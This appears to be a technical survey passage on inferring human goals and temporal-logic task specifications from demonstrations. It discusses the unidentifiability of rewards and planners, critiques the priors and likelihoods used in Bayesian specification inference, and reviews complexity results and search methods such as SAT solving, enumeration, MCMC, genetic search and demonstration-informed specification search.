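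For any compatible pair, applying p to R is a trivial operation that gives π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. Each absurd pair can be built from π with a few short instructions, so it is not much more complex than π. All three are therefore within a small constant of the minimum in any reasonable language. The paper acknowledges that one can invent a language in which the true pair has the code "0" and everything else is very long. Using that language would amount to writing in the answer by hand.

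They also prove that if a pair (p, R) is compatible with π, then so is (−p, −R), where −p does for any reward what p does for the negative of that reward. For example, a person who wants to recharge and plans well behaves exactly like one who wants to avoid recharging and plans as badly as possible. Negating both parts takes only a few more symbols, so the true pair and its negation have comparable complexity. An assistant that accepted the negated pair would work against the person it was meant to help.

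The sign flip applies exactly to the maximum causal entropy model. Replacing the goal φ with ¬φ and θ with −θ changes the value of a successful episode from θ to 0 and that of a failed one from 0 to −θ. Every value drops by θ, so the differences between actions and the probability of every demonstration stay the same. ¬φ is only one symbol longer than φ, so its length hardly counts against it. The flipped version is excluded by the assumption that θ is not negative or, in the older model, by the rule by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues that demonstrators do no worse than chance. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as acting sensibly and cannot come from observed behaviour alone.

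The weakest part of Armstrong and Mindermann's case is their conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate (irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine), that people's judgements of rationality vary with culture and even with the order of questions, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating wants from mistakes. A critic can answer that this shows only that the true pair is complex, and the policy is complex too. If a person's behaviour comes from wants and a planning process, then describing those two might be the shortest way to describe the behaviour, and the absurd pairs, which are built from the policy, would be slightly longer. Their best counter is that the true pair also determines how far each action falls short of the ideal in every situation. The policy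 does not obviously contain that information, so the true pair has to encode something extra unless there is a short way to derive it from the policy.

A slight difference in length could matter more than "comparable complexity" suggests. If negating both parts adds ten bits, a simplicity prior favours the true pair over the negated pair by about a thousand to one. But no observation can increase those odds, and in a language where the negated pair was shorter, the prior would favour it instead.

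Another objection is that the same argument would rule out relying on simplicity in physics. One can describe the history of the universe with ordinary laws and initial conditions, or with a "law" that lists everything that happens, but physicists do not conclude that simplicity is useless. The follow-up post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* replies that it does not matter in practice which of two physical theories a physicist uses if their predictions are identical. The choice between two reward functions that predict the same behaviour does matter, since a helper would do opposite things for someone who wants R and someone who wants −R. The reply is convincing when the observer intends to act on the goal, and less relevant when the observer is only forecasting what the person will do next.

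To use what people say as evidence about their goals, an observer has to assume that people's statements about their own goals tend to be true. Someone who remarks "I should be exercising instead of watching television" seems to be pointing out a mistake in their own planning. But speaking is also behaviour, and the negated pair explains the remark equally well, as the words of someone who is bad at misleading others. The assumption that rules out this explanation is mild and probably good, but it is again normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

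Research on goal grammars mostly avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance and putting a prior only on goals. The observer then treats every consistent quirk as part of the goal. Suppose a robot's operator always steers it over a brown tile before recharging, even when the robot is dry, out of habit. With a fixed planner, each demonstration is further evidence for the goal "visit brown before yellow". An observer who also allowed for habits would have to compare the prior probability of an extra clause in the goal with that of an extra habit in the planner. If the two probabilities were about equal and both explanations fit the detour equally well, more demonstrations of the same kind would not help the observer choose between them.

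## Inferring task orders under three priors

Shah and colleagues ran the same program on the same demonstrations under different priors, which directly tests how much the prior affects the inferred specification. Their method, Bayesian specification inference, first appeared in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018). Later versions added labelled failures, a set of simulated air exercises and, in 2023, a comparison with a stronger competing program.

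### The template

Every candidate formula joins three lists of clauses with "and":

- Always clauses, G τ. For example, the demonstrator's wrists never come too close to the centrepiece.
- Eventually clauses, π → F ω. For example, if the menu includes dessert, the dessert spoon ends up on the table.
- Ordering clauses, π → (¬ω₂ U ω₁). For example, if the meal needs the large plate, the small plate does not go down before it.

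The conditions π are fixed at the start of the episode, and the demonstrator cannot control them. Given the propositions and conditions, inferring the goal means deciding which clauses to include.

The ordering list contains every pair, including pairs that follow from others. The order "large plate, small plate, bowl" therefore has three ordering clauses, although two of them imply the third. An ordering clause can also make an eventually clause redundant, because ¬b U a is true only if a happens. The likelihood depends on the number of clauses, so these redundant clauses affect the result.

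### Three ways to draw an order

For the always and eventually lists, the prior includes each possible clause independently with probability 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. It therefore favours formulas with more clauses, the opposite of a simplicity prior. In the table-setting task, with one centrepiece and eight pieces to place, the formula with all nine of these clauses is 4^9 = 262,144 times as probable as the formula with none before the observer sees any data.

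The three priors differ only in how they draw the ordering clauses.

**Single chain.** Shuffle the tasks and require exactly that order. All n! orders are equally probable, and nothing looser is possible.

**Sets of chains.** This prior puts the tasks in a random order and splits that order into chains, with a new chain starting after each task with probability 0.3. Tasks in the same chain must happen in the order drawn, and tasks in different chains do not constrain each other. If the order drawn is plate, bowl, fork, spoon and a new chain starts only after the bowl, the rules are "plate before bowl" and "fork before spoon".

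The **forest** prior shuffles the tasks and inserts them one at a time. Each task either starts a new tree, with weight N_new = 5, or joins an existing tree, with weight equal to the number of tasks in that tree. A task that joins a tree goes somewhere below its root, and the prior repeats the same random choice among the branches there. A task can be done only after every task above it. The second task joins the first with probability 1/6, and if it does, the third joins them with probability 2/7.

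The published settings imply the following for four tasks:

| | Single chain | Sets of chains | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different orderings it can express | 24 | 73 | 125 |
| Probability of a full order | 100% | 34% | 0.014% |
| Probability of no ordering rules | 0% | 2.7% | 37% |
| Average number of ordering clauses | 6 | 3.4 | 0.9 |

The last column conflicts with Shah and colleagues' report that the forest prior is biased towards long chains, which they use to explain several results. With the published setting, N_new = 5, the prior is strongly biased against long chains. A full chain of four tasks has probability 1/6 × (2/7 × 1/6) × (3/8 × 2/7 × 1/6), or 1 in 7,056. Setting N_new to 1 would raise this to 1 in 24. Either the software used a different setting from the published one, or the long chains in the results came from something other than the prior.

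None of the three priors can express a task with two prerequisites that may come in either order, because a task in a forest has at most one task directly above it. Such tasks are common. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cloud computing, where launching a server requires both a network switch and a security rule. Four tasks have 219 possible partial orders (sets of consistent "before" rules), and forests can express 125 of them.

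NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, published the reviews of the 2018 paper, and one reviewer asked why it did not merge the three priors into one, with a probability of 1/3 for each. For four tasks, the merged prior would give 45 per cent to full orders and 13 per cent to no ordering rules. The observer would no longer have to guess the shape of the order in advance, and the posterior would indicate which of the three priors best explained the data. The experiments keep the priors separate, which makes them easier to compare but leaves the choice to the user.

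### Testing the clause count

The likelihood needs no model of the environment. For a formula with N clauses, the method treats all 2ᴺ combinations of true and false clauses as equally likely by chance, so a demonstration that satisfies the formula contributes a factor of 2ᴺ to the formula's likelihood. Shah and colleagues point out that this matches the maximum entropy likelihood for a nearly perfect demonstrator if random behaviour satisfies each clause with probability 1/2, independently of the others.

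That assumption fails for ordering clauses. If a demonstrator does each of four tasks once and is equally likely to choose any permitted order, the correct factor is 24 divided by the number of permitted orders.

| Goal | Ordering clauses | Factor from clause count | Correct factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| a before b | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| a before b, c before d | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| a before b before c | 3 | 8 | 6 |
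| a before everything else | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Full order | 6 | 64 | 24 |

The count is exact when the rules concern separate pairs of tasks and too high when the pairs overlap. A full order of n tasks has n(n−1)/2 clauses, so the count is 2 to that power, while the true number of orders is n factorial. For five tasks, the count is 1,024 and the true number is 120. The error multiplies with each demonstration, so after ten demonstrations of a full order of five tasks, its odds against "no ordering rules" are too high by a factor of about two billion.

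Using a factor of 64 per demonstration instead of the correct 24 can change the inferred goal even with very little data. Suppose someone with no preference about order does four tasks in the same order three times, out of habit. The published forest prior favours "no ordering rules" over that order by 63,000 to 1. Three demonstrations multiply the odds of the full order by 64³, or 262,144, putting it ahead by about 4 to 1. With the correct factor of 24³, or 13,824, "no ordering rules" would still lead by more than 4 to 1. Under the sets-of-chains prior, the full order leads by 34 to 1 after a single demonstration, and by 13 to 1 even with the correct factor.

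For always clauses, the error depends on the map. If a random robot would avoid a threat 90 per cent of the time, the odds should rise by a factor of only 1.11, but counting clauses doubles them. A redundant clause also doubles the odds with every demonstration. For example, adding "eventually place the large plate" to a formula that already requires the large plate before the small one does not change which traces satisfy it.

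The prior and the likelihood therefore both favour longer formulas. After n successful demonstrations that all satisfy an "always" or "eventually" clause, the odds for including it are 4 × 2ⁿ to 1. After five demonstrations, the odds are 128 to 1, whether or not the demonstrator cares about the clause. If all the demonstrations are successful, only a demonstration that breaks the clause can count as evidence against it.

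Shah and colleagues set ε, the penalty for breaking a formula, to 4 × log 2 × (the largest possible number of clauses), so that one violation would cancel the contribution of four satisfying demonstrations. For the table-setting task, which has at most 37 clauses, ε is about 103. This value only makes sense as a logarithm, meaning that a violation lowers the likelihood by a factor of at least e¹⁰³. However, the equations in the paper and in the 2018 conference poster use ε as an ordinary probability weight. Taken literally, a weight of 103 would make a trace that breaks a six-clause formula more likely than one that satisfies it, since 2⁶ is 64.

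As a comparison, Shah and colleagues also tried a fixed-noise likelihood, which ignores length.

### The synthetic missions

An agent moves around a flat map with points to visit and five threats. The threats' positions change with every demonstration, and the agent no longer has to visit a point if a threat covers it. The program draws 10,000 samples from the posterior and discards the first 100. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes a change to the current formula and accepts or rejects it. The similarity between an inferred formula and the true one is the number of clauses they share, divided by the number of distinct clauses in the two combined.

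In the first scenario, the agent had to visit four points in a fixed order. Under the single-chain prior, the clause-counting likelihood came closer to the complete formula than the likelihood that ignores length, which favoured short, uninformative formulas. This supports the size principle, but the prior already assumed a full order.

Shah and colleagues then compared the other two priors on the same scenario. With a few demonstrations, inference with the forest prior recovered more of the correct ordering rules. With more demonstrations, inference with the sets-of-chains prior recovered the exact order, while inference with the forest prior still had not after 30.

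The early advantage is the opposite of what we would expect from the published settings. In a smaller case with three tasks and one demonstration, an exact calculation with the clause-counting likelihood gives an average of 2.0 ordering clauses under the sets-of-chains prior and 0.5 under the forest prior.

The later failure is even harder to attribute to the prior. The forest prior favours a formula that omits only the rule "3 before 4" over the full order 1, 2, 3, 4 by 10 to 1, but each demonstration doubles the odds of the full order. After 30 demonstrations the full order should lead by about 100 million to 1, and an exact calculation would have found it. Probably either the sampler had not reached the best formula or the software differed from the published description.

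The 2023 account of the sampler contains another discrepancy. In its worked example, the program proposes formulas from the prior and accepts them by comparing posterior probabilities, which counts the prior twice. When proposals come from the prior, the correct rule compares only likelihoods. The mistake may be confined to the example, since webppl, a general-purpose program, did the actual sampling.

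In the second scenario, three of five points had to come in a fixed order and the other two could come at any time. With either prior, the true formula was among the five most probable candidates after ten or more demonstrations. The third scenario had five points and no ordering rules. With either prior, the true formula ranked first from ten demonstrations on, although the forest prior left more probability on formulas with unnecessary rules. The agent's demonstrations varied in these scenarios, so they soon ruled out orders that had appeared by chance.

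The only rival program in the synthetic tests was TempLogIn, which searches formulas of signal temporal logic in order of length. It took 33 minutes with three clauses, and its formulas captured none of the required behaviour. With five or ten clauses, it did not finish within 24 hours. Shah and colleagues' program averaged 10 minutes for five demonstrations and 90 minutes for fifty. One NIPS reviewer mistakenly criticised their framework for having to check all short formulas before longer ones, which is how TempLogIn works. Another reviewer objected, with more justification, that the experiments reported only one run, although both the demonstrations and the sampler vary from run to run.

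### Setting the table

Six people gave 71 demonstrations of setting a dinner table with up to eight pieces, depending on the menu, while keeping their wrists away from a centrepiece. A motion-capture system tracked the pieces and wrists, and marks on the table showed where each piece belonged. The true formula had one always clause, eight eventually clauses and three ordering clauses, which required the large plate to be placed before the small plate and both before the bowl. In some settings these three pieces were stacked, so their order was partly a physical necessity.

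The 2018 paper reports that, with the sets-of-chains prior, the program identified the true formula at every sample size. (The 2023 version reports only that the true formula was among the top five candidates.) With the forest prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula had an extra rule, "fork before spoon", which four of the demonstrations violated.

This looks like a case where the prior decided the goal, but the arithmetic points elsewhere. Adding "fork before spoon" lowers a formula's prior by a factor of 2.6 under sets of chains and by a factor of 10 under the forest. These factors are tiny beside the evidence from 71 demonstrations:

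- If ε is a logarithm, the 67 demonstrations that obey the rule multiply its odds by 2⁶⁷, but the four violations divide them by at least 2⁵⁹². The rule should lose under both priors.
- If ε is an ordinary weight of 103, each violation divides the odds by only about 40. The rule should win under both priors, by more than a trillion to one.

Either way, an exact calculation would give the same answer under both priors, so the difference probably comes from incomplete sampling or unpublished details of the software.

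The headline result, a similarity above 90 per cent, is also less demanding than it sounds. The true formula plus "fork before spoon" scores 12/13, or 0.92. A formula with all the always and eventually clauses but no ordering rules scores 9/12, or 0.75. The prior includes always and eventually clauses with probability 0.8, and all nine available clauses of these kinds are true, so the task could not show the errors that come from including them too readily.

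*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* describes a later study with a less favourable task. People taught a robot with two demonstrations and then judged three attempts that it chose to resolve its uncertainty. When every piece had to go on the table, the true formula ranked first for 14 of 21 participants. When the fork and knife were optional and the small plate was forbidden, it ranked first for 2 of 6. The second group is too small for a firm comparison, but the 0.8 prior does predict a drop. The robot made no mistakes in any participant's three final test runs, so it could behave correctly even when the true formula did not rank first.

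### Judging air exercises

Shah and colleagues also applied the method to simulated air-combat training missions, each with 18 friendly aircraft. An expert judged 24 missions on three objectives: gaining air superiority, destroying a target within a time window, and losing no more than 25 per cent of friendly aircraft. In each of four runs, the program trained on the expert's judgments of 18 missions, using a list of propositions chosen with expert help, and then predicted the judgments for the other six. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number where 1 is perfect.

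| Classifier | Air superiority | Target destroyed | Friendly losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of recurrent network | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Transformer | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Formula, sets-of-chains prior | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Formula, forest prior | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

The recurrent networks were a very weak baseline because they predicted the more common verdict every time. That strategy scores 0.533 if 16 of 24 missions share a verdict and 0.481 if 15 do, and these are exactly the networks' scores in the earlier version. The transformer, a newer type of neural network that Shah and colleagues added in 2023, beat the formulas on two of the three objectives.

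The formulas have the advantage that people can read them, and the formula for friendly losses shows what the method gets wrong. One of the propositions was "friendly losses are below 25 per cent", so a single always clause would have stated the objective. The inferred formula also required that:

- nobody ever fire on the strike aircraft or shoot one down;
- friendly forces destroy 75 per cent of the enemy fighters;
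- the strike aircraft reach their target phase and release their weapons.

Shah and colleagues explain that these events often accompanied success. Their prior and likelihood turn such coincidences into requirements, because a clause that holds in 15 successful missions gets odds of about 131,000 to 1. Labelled failures do little to remove the clause, since a formula already gets nearly full credit for rejecting a failure and an extra clause only makes rejection easier. The formula for destroying the target likewise required every enemy aircraft to be shot down, a condition described in the 2023 paper as apparently unnecessary.

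When the program trained on all 24 missions and then predicted those same missions, the F1 scores were 0.96, 0.92 and 0.96. For air superiority, the score fell to 0.67 on unseen missions, which suggests that much of the inferred formula described chance features of the sample.

In a final test, the programs learned from successes only. The transformer then accepted every mission, as expected of a classifier trained without any failures. The formulas rejected 63 per cent of failed missions for air superiority and all of them for the target objective. But the published scores are consistent with a test set of four successes and eight failures, in which the formulas for these two objectives each rejected two successes. A method designed to learn from successes alone would have been a fairer comparison than the transformer.

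One NIPS reviewer of the 2018 paper, which predates the air exercises, complained of "very weak experiments." The exercises address part of that complaint, since the missions are complicated and the expert's criteria were not written as formulas in advance. But people still chose the propositions by hand, and with 24 missions, changing a single verdict can noticeably change a score. Every experiment uses the same inclusion probability, chain-breaking probability and N_new, so the results don't show how sensitive the inferred goals are to those values.

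### When people repeat themselves

In *Efficient Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Human Demonstrations using Experiment Design*, Sobti, Shome and Kavraki (2023) tested the method independently with a forest prior. Twenty people steered a dot to four coloured diamonds while avoiding two rectangles, producing 600 demonstrations. Each person had one of four goals: a full order, no order, blue before green, or blue before both green and yellow.

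When the layout stayed the same, the program did well only on the full order. People who had no ordering rules to follow tended to take much the same route every time, and the program inferred that the route was required. For "blue before green", it did not converge on the right formula within ten demonstrations.

Changing the layout at random helped, but Sobti and colleagues got better results by choosing layouts to test rules to which the program currently assigned a high probability. If one of these was "red before blue", they placed blue on the way to red, so that a person free to choose would probably visit blue first. Someone who went around blue to reach red first gave much stronger evidence for the rule. With these layouts, the average error became low within ten demonstrations for all four goals. The prior and the likelihood were the same in every condition, so the gain came entirely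 from more varied demonstrations.

The simulations in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* help to separate the prior from the other possible causes of this overconfidence. In each of 200 runs per setting, the true formula was drawn from the prior, so with the right likelihood and an exact calculation, the program's confidence should match its accuracy on average. Yet the version that learned only from demonstrations was often confident in wrong formulas, so the fault must lie in the likelihood or the sampling. The paper suggests that repeated demonstrations gave high probability to formulas with too many rules, which fits the finding that the clause count gives too much credit to full orders.

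Li and colleagues replace both the restricted priors and the clause count. They infer the workflow behind successful runs by AI agents, using a prior that can cover every partial order. Each action gets a random list of K numbers, and action a must precede action b if a's number is higher in every position. K = 1 always gives a full order. A larger K leaves more pairs unordered, because two actions can occur in either order if each has the higher number in some position.

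Their likelihood follows the trace one step at a time. At each step, the agent chooses among the actions whose prerequisites are complete, with a preference for actions that unlock many others and a small chance of a slip. A full order leaves only one available action at each step. With no rules and four actions, the choices have probabilities 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. Ignoring slips, a trace therefore favours the full order over no rules by exactly 24 to 1, compared with 64 to 1 under the clause count. The calculation also avoids counting all the orders that a set of rules permits, for which no fast general method is known. Long traces remain difficult for these methods. *A Differentiable Bayesian Relaxation for Latent Partial-Order Inference* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no rules with smooth approximations to make the search faster.

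Even this approach needs varied data. Li and colleagues note that an observer can tell that two actions may happen in either order only if the traces include both orders. When the evidence is unclear, they prefer to keep a rule, and they include any with a posterior probability of at least 1/3. This is sensible for running a workflow, because an unnecessary rule only wastes some time, while a missing one can crash the system. Shah and colleagues similarly say that extra ordering rules do not cause incorrect behaviour. That is true for a robot that carries out the task itself, but an observer who uses the same formula to judge other people's work will reject some good work.

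## Searching an infinite space of formulas

A prior and a likelihood give every formula a score, but the observer still has to find the one with the best score. Even with a sensible prior and likelihood, the observer can infer the wrong goal because the search never tried the right formula. In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, the correct order of four points should have been favored by about 100 million to 1 after 30 demonstrations, yet the program did not return it, possibly because its sampler never tried that order.

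### Why the search is hard

In the grammar with four colours, three operators that apply to one formula and two that join a pair, each extra symbol multiplies the number of formulas by about 8.7 once formulas are long. There are about a million formulas of up to eight symbols and more than a trillion of exactly fifteen, the length of the full gridworld task in its compact form. A computer that scored a million formulas a second would take about two weeks to score the fifteen-symbol formulas alone. It would take about 16,000 years if each formula needed 0.4 seconds, as the exact counts did in the first gridworld experiment.

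Programs that train neural networks search huge spaces by following a gradient, since a small change in a weight makes a small change in the error. Formulas have no gradient to follow, because there is no operator halfway between F and G. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that gradients are undefined for both the demonstrator's success rate and the random satisfaction rate.

A small change to a formula can also reverse its meaning. For example, ¬F red means "never touch red". Replacing the ¬ with F gives F F red, which means "touch red at some point".

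### Complexity results

Most of the theory concerns labelled examples. The problem is to decide, given some successes, some failures and a limit k, whether there is a formula of at most k symbols that is true of every success and false of every failure. An observer faces this problem if its prior depends only on a formula's length and its likelihood rules out any formula that gets a label wrong.

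Checking a proposed formula is easy, so the problem is in NP when k is not too large. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) proves that the problem is also NP-hard for full LTL on infinite traces, so a fast general method for finding formulas would solve every other problem in NP quickly. Whether such a method exists is the open question of P versus NP.

For finite traces, Fijalkow and Lagarde began the study with three restricted languages in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (2021). Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, extended it to every combination of F, G, X, "and" and "or", without negation or "until". With a fixed alphabet, the problem has a polynomial-time solution if the language contains none of these pairs:

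- X with "and"
- X with "or"
- F with "and"
- G with "or"

The problem is NP-complete with any of the pairs of operators, even when the traces use only two or three letters. The goal "visit a and then b" uses only F and "and", so the problem is hard even for very simple languages.

One of their proofs shows why the problem is hard. Suppose every successful robot visited several landmarks and the one failed robot visited none. The formula F(a ∨ b ∨ …) separates the successes from the failure if each successful robot visited at least one of the landmarks it lists. Finding the shortest such list is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. If the number of landmarks is fixed, a computer can try every list, so the search in this language is hard only when the number of landmarks can grow.

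Settling for a slightly longer formula does not always help. For formulas built from X and "and", Mascle and colleagues give a polynomial-time method whose formulas are at most three times as long as the shortest, and they prove that no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the shortest length unless P = NP. A factor of three matters a lot to an observer whose prior favors short formulas. If each symbol makes a formula ten times less probable, a formula of fifteen symbols has a prior probability ten billion times lower than one of five.

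All these results describe the worst case. Real demonstrations may be much easier, and the methods below rely on that.

### Enumeration by size

The simplest method tries all formulas of size 1, then size 2, and so on. Mascle and colleagues bound its running time by a constant multiple of (4m + 20)ᵏ × n × ℓ, for m letters, formulas of size k, and n traces of length ℓ. The time grows linearly with the amount of data but exponentially with formula size.

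Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, describe a fast version due to Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger:

1. For each trace, write every proposition as a row of bits, with a 1 at each step where it is true.
2. Build each larger formula from smaller ones and compute its row from theirs. For X, this only means shifting the row one place to the left.
3. If a new formula has the same rows as an earlier one on every trace, discard it.
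4. Stop at the first formula whose rows begin with 1 on every success and 0 on every failure.

In the earlier trace of plain, blue, plain, brown and yellow tiles, the row for "brown" is 00010, the row for X brown is 00100, and the row for F brown is 11110. F F brown has the same row as F brown, so the program discards it. A five-step trace has only 32 possible rows, so with this trace alone at most 32 of the 48 million formulas of size ten would survive. More and longer traces allow more distinct rows, so the program discards fewer formulas.

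The discarding step is safe for finding a shortest formula that fits the labels, but it can mislead an observer who wants a posterior. On this trace, F yellow and G ¬red ("never touch red") both have the row 11111. The program keeps F yellow because it is shorter and discards G ¬red, although the two goals lead to different behaviour elsewhere. To account for both goals, the observer has to store the discarded formulas along with their prior probabilities.

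Enumeration works well when the goal is short. Bathie and colleagues found that it could not go much beyond size 8.

### Exact search with a SAT solver

A SAT solver takes a set of yes-or-no constraints and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran used one to build what was, to their knowledge, the first program that could learn unrestricted LTL formulas without templates. It works as follows:

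1. Start with n = 1, and number the parts of an unknown formula from 1 to n, with each part numbered after the parts inside it.
2. Create variables for the formula's shape, which record the symbol at each part and the parts it applies to.
3. For each trace, create a variable y(i, t) that records whether part i is true at step t. Add constraints that give each operator its meaning. For example, if part 2 is F applied to part 1, then y(2, t) is true exactly when y(1, t′) is true at step t or some later step t′.
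4. Require y(n, 0) to be true for every success and false for every failure.
5. Run the solver. If it proves that no solution exists, increase n by one and repeat.

Neider and Gavran wrote the constraints for infinite traces that end in a repeating loop, but note that the method adapts easily to finite traces. The first formula the method finds is guaranteed to be a smallest one, because the solver has already ruled out every smaller size.

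The program treats the "smallest" formula as the one with the fewest distinct parts, not the fewest symbols. The formula (a U G b) ∨ F G b has eight symbols but only six distinct parts, because G b appears twice. Repeating a part adds almost nothing to a formula's size under this measure, whereas under a grammar that draws symbols one at a time, every copy lowers the formula's probability, so choosing a measure also means choosing a prior over formulas.

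The experiments used 192 sets of 50 to 5,000 traces. The program often ran out of time on sets of more than about 2,000 traces. A second version runs the solver on small subsets and joins the resulting formulas in a decision tree. With subsets of three, it finished all 192 sets in an average of 21 seconds. Its formulas were 1.41 times as large on average, although about 70 per cent were the same size as the smallest.

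A user can also give the solver extra constraints, such as a required proposition or a limited set of operators. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* presents ATLAS, a program that accepts such constraints and performs as well as or better than the leading tools. A strict constraint acts as a prior that gives zero probability to every formula that breaks it.

SAT-based search suits clean labels and cases where someone needs proof that no smaller formula fits. It does not by itself handle unlabelled demonstrations.

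### Pruning by logical implication

When scoring a formula takes a lot of computation, the program can use logic to avoid scoring some of them. Suppose all five demonstrations satisfy both "reach yellow" and "reach yellow and never touch red". The longer goal implies the shorter one, so a robot moving at random satisfies the longer goal no more often than the shorter one. Under the maximum entropy likelihood, the longer goal must then score at least as high, so the program can skip the shorter one.

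Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used implications between formulas to skip some calculations in their first gridworld experiment, which had 930 candidates. A SAT solver first found which candidates implied others. The program then started from "false", which implies everything, and moved step by step to weaker formulas. For each formula, it counted how many demonstrations satisfied it, which is quick. If just as many demonstrations satisfied an immediately stronger formula, the program skipped the candidate. Otherwise, it computed the candidate's random satisfaction rate.

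The program computed 172 rates instead of 930 and finished in about 95 seconds. The implications depend only on the formulas, so the observer can reuse them on another map.

The shortcut assumes that all 930 candidates have the same prior. With a prior that favours short formulas, "reach yellow" could have the higher posterior despite its lower likelihood, and skipping it would give the wrong answer. A safe rule would skip a formula only when the stronger one also has at least as high a prior.

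Pruning suits a finite set of candidates whose likelihoods are slow to calculate. It requires the full list of candidates in advance, so it cannot search an unrestricted grammar.

### Random-walk sampling

A random walk, the kind of search that Shah and colleagues used, changes one formula step by step. A common move for a grammar treats the formula as a tree: choose one symbol at random, delete it together with everything it applies to, and draw a replacement from the grammar. If the current formula is φ and the proposal is φ′, the walk accepts with probability

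min(1, [P(D | φ′) / P(D | φ)] × [size of φ / size of φ′])

and otherwise stays where it is. This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule for the move. The prior does not appear because the replacement already comes from it, and the sizes correct for the number of symbols the walk could have chosen. In the long run, the walk visits each formula in proportion to its posterior probability.

Suppose the current formula is F yellow ∧ G ¬red, which has six symbols. The walk picks the G, deletes G ¬red and draws the drying rule, ¬F(blue ∧ (¬brown U yellow)), in its place. The new formula has eleven symbols, and its log likelihood in Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's gridworld is 15, up from 4. The acceptance ratio is e¹¹ × 6/11, or about 33,000, so the walk always accepts the new formula.

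The walk would very rarely make that proposal. Under the four-proposition grammar with the weights used earlier, the drying rule written this way has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The walk also has to pick the right one of six symbols, so it would make this move about once in 300 million tries. Smaller steps help only if the intermediate formulas also score reasonably well. Templates make useful moves far more common because a single move can add or remove a whole clause. A language model can also propose candidates.

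Sampling suits an observer who wants probabilities for many goals instead of one best formula. These probabilities are unreliable if the walk has not run long enough to move freely between the main candidates.

### Genetic search

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, kept a population of 100 formulas. Over 50 generations, their program made new formulas by swapping branches between existing ones and changing symbols at random. It gave each formula two scores, one for how few symbols it had and one for how well it distinguished the demonstrations from random behaviour.

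The second score uses the "violation cost", the smallest number of time steps someone would have to delete for the rest of the trace to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. The program subtracts the violation cost of random behaviour from that of the demonstrations. It returns every formula that no other formula beats on both scores, so the user does not have to choose a penalty per symbol beforehand.

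The price still matters when the user picks a goal. In a test with a vacuum robot, three of the formulas on offer were:

| Formula | Symbols | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| G roomClean | 2 | −208.70 |
| G F roomClean | 3 | −216.91 |
| G((X roomClean) ∨ vacuum) | 5 | −217.41 |

Among these formulas, a penalty above about 8.2 per symbol selects "always clean", a penalty between 0.25 and 8.2 selects "clean again and again", and a lower penalty selects the longest formula. The penalty has the same role as a prior on formula length.

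None of the three was the demonstrator's formula, G((X vacuum) U roomClean), which means roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The program did generate that formula, which has five symbols and scored −215.79. More searching could not have helped, because G F roomClean was both shorter and better at explaining the demonstrations.

When the score used the robot's actions, runs on this 77-state world took about nine hours on average, or nearly seven seconds for each of roughly 5,000 formulas. Kasenberg and Scheutz expect such a search to favour simple formulas that explain the behaviour fairly well over complex ones that explain it better. Genetic search is useful when the score has no structure that a solver could exploit and the user wants to see several trade-offs. However, it doesn't guarantee finding the best formulas, and it changes formulas without regard to their meaning.

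### Demonstration Informed Specification Search

The search can use the demonstrations to choose which change to try. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) assumes that a demonstrator completes the task fairly efficiently. If a much more efficient path than the demonstrator's would satisfy a candidate goal, that path probably violates the true goal. The search can then use it as a counterexample, so nobody has to demonstrate a failure. Under the paper's assumptions, the search returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations.

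Demonstration Informed Specification Search, by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, extends the idea to worlds with chance events and demonstrators who make mistakes. It guesses which unseen paths would count as successes or failures, fits small automata to those guesses, and repeats.

Suppose the observer already knows that the robot must avoid lava and recharge. The wind pushes the robot into water, and it walks to a brown tile before it heads for the charger. A robot with only those two goals would probably go straight to the charger, so the detour is surprising. It would make sense if going straight there from the water counted as a failure. The program therefore adds the direct path to its examples as a failure, and one of the simplest automata that agrees with this label contains the rule that a wet robot must dry off on a brown tile before recharging.

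Each round of the search has five steps:

1. **Fit.** A SAT-based program lists the 20 smallest automata that agree with the labels guessed so far and draws one, with a preference for small ones.
2. **Predict.** A planner uses the maximum causal entropy model to work out how an agent with that goal would behave.
3. **Compare.** At each point where the demonstrator could have done something else, the program calculates how the surprise of the demonstrations would change if the alternatives became more valuable.
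4. **Relabel.** It chooses a point where this effect is large and samples a path that leaves the demonstration there. If the alternatives look too attractive, it takes a path that the automaton accepts and labels it a failure. If they do not look attractive enough, it takes a rejected path and labels it a success.
5. **Keep or reject.** It scores the automaton and decides whether to continue from it.

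The third step provides a gradient, which formulas lack, because the values of alternatives are ordinary numbers. Suppose the robot has two options and takes the one with value Q, while the other has value V. The surprise is −ln[e^Q / (e^Q + e^V)], and its derivative with respect to V is e^V / (e^Q + e^V), which is the probability the model gave to the option the robot did not take. If a candidate goal predicts an 80 per cent chance of going straight to the charger and the robot makes a detour, the derivative is 0.8, so the program can reduce the surprise substantially by making the direct path less valuable.

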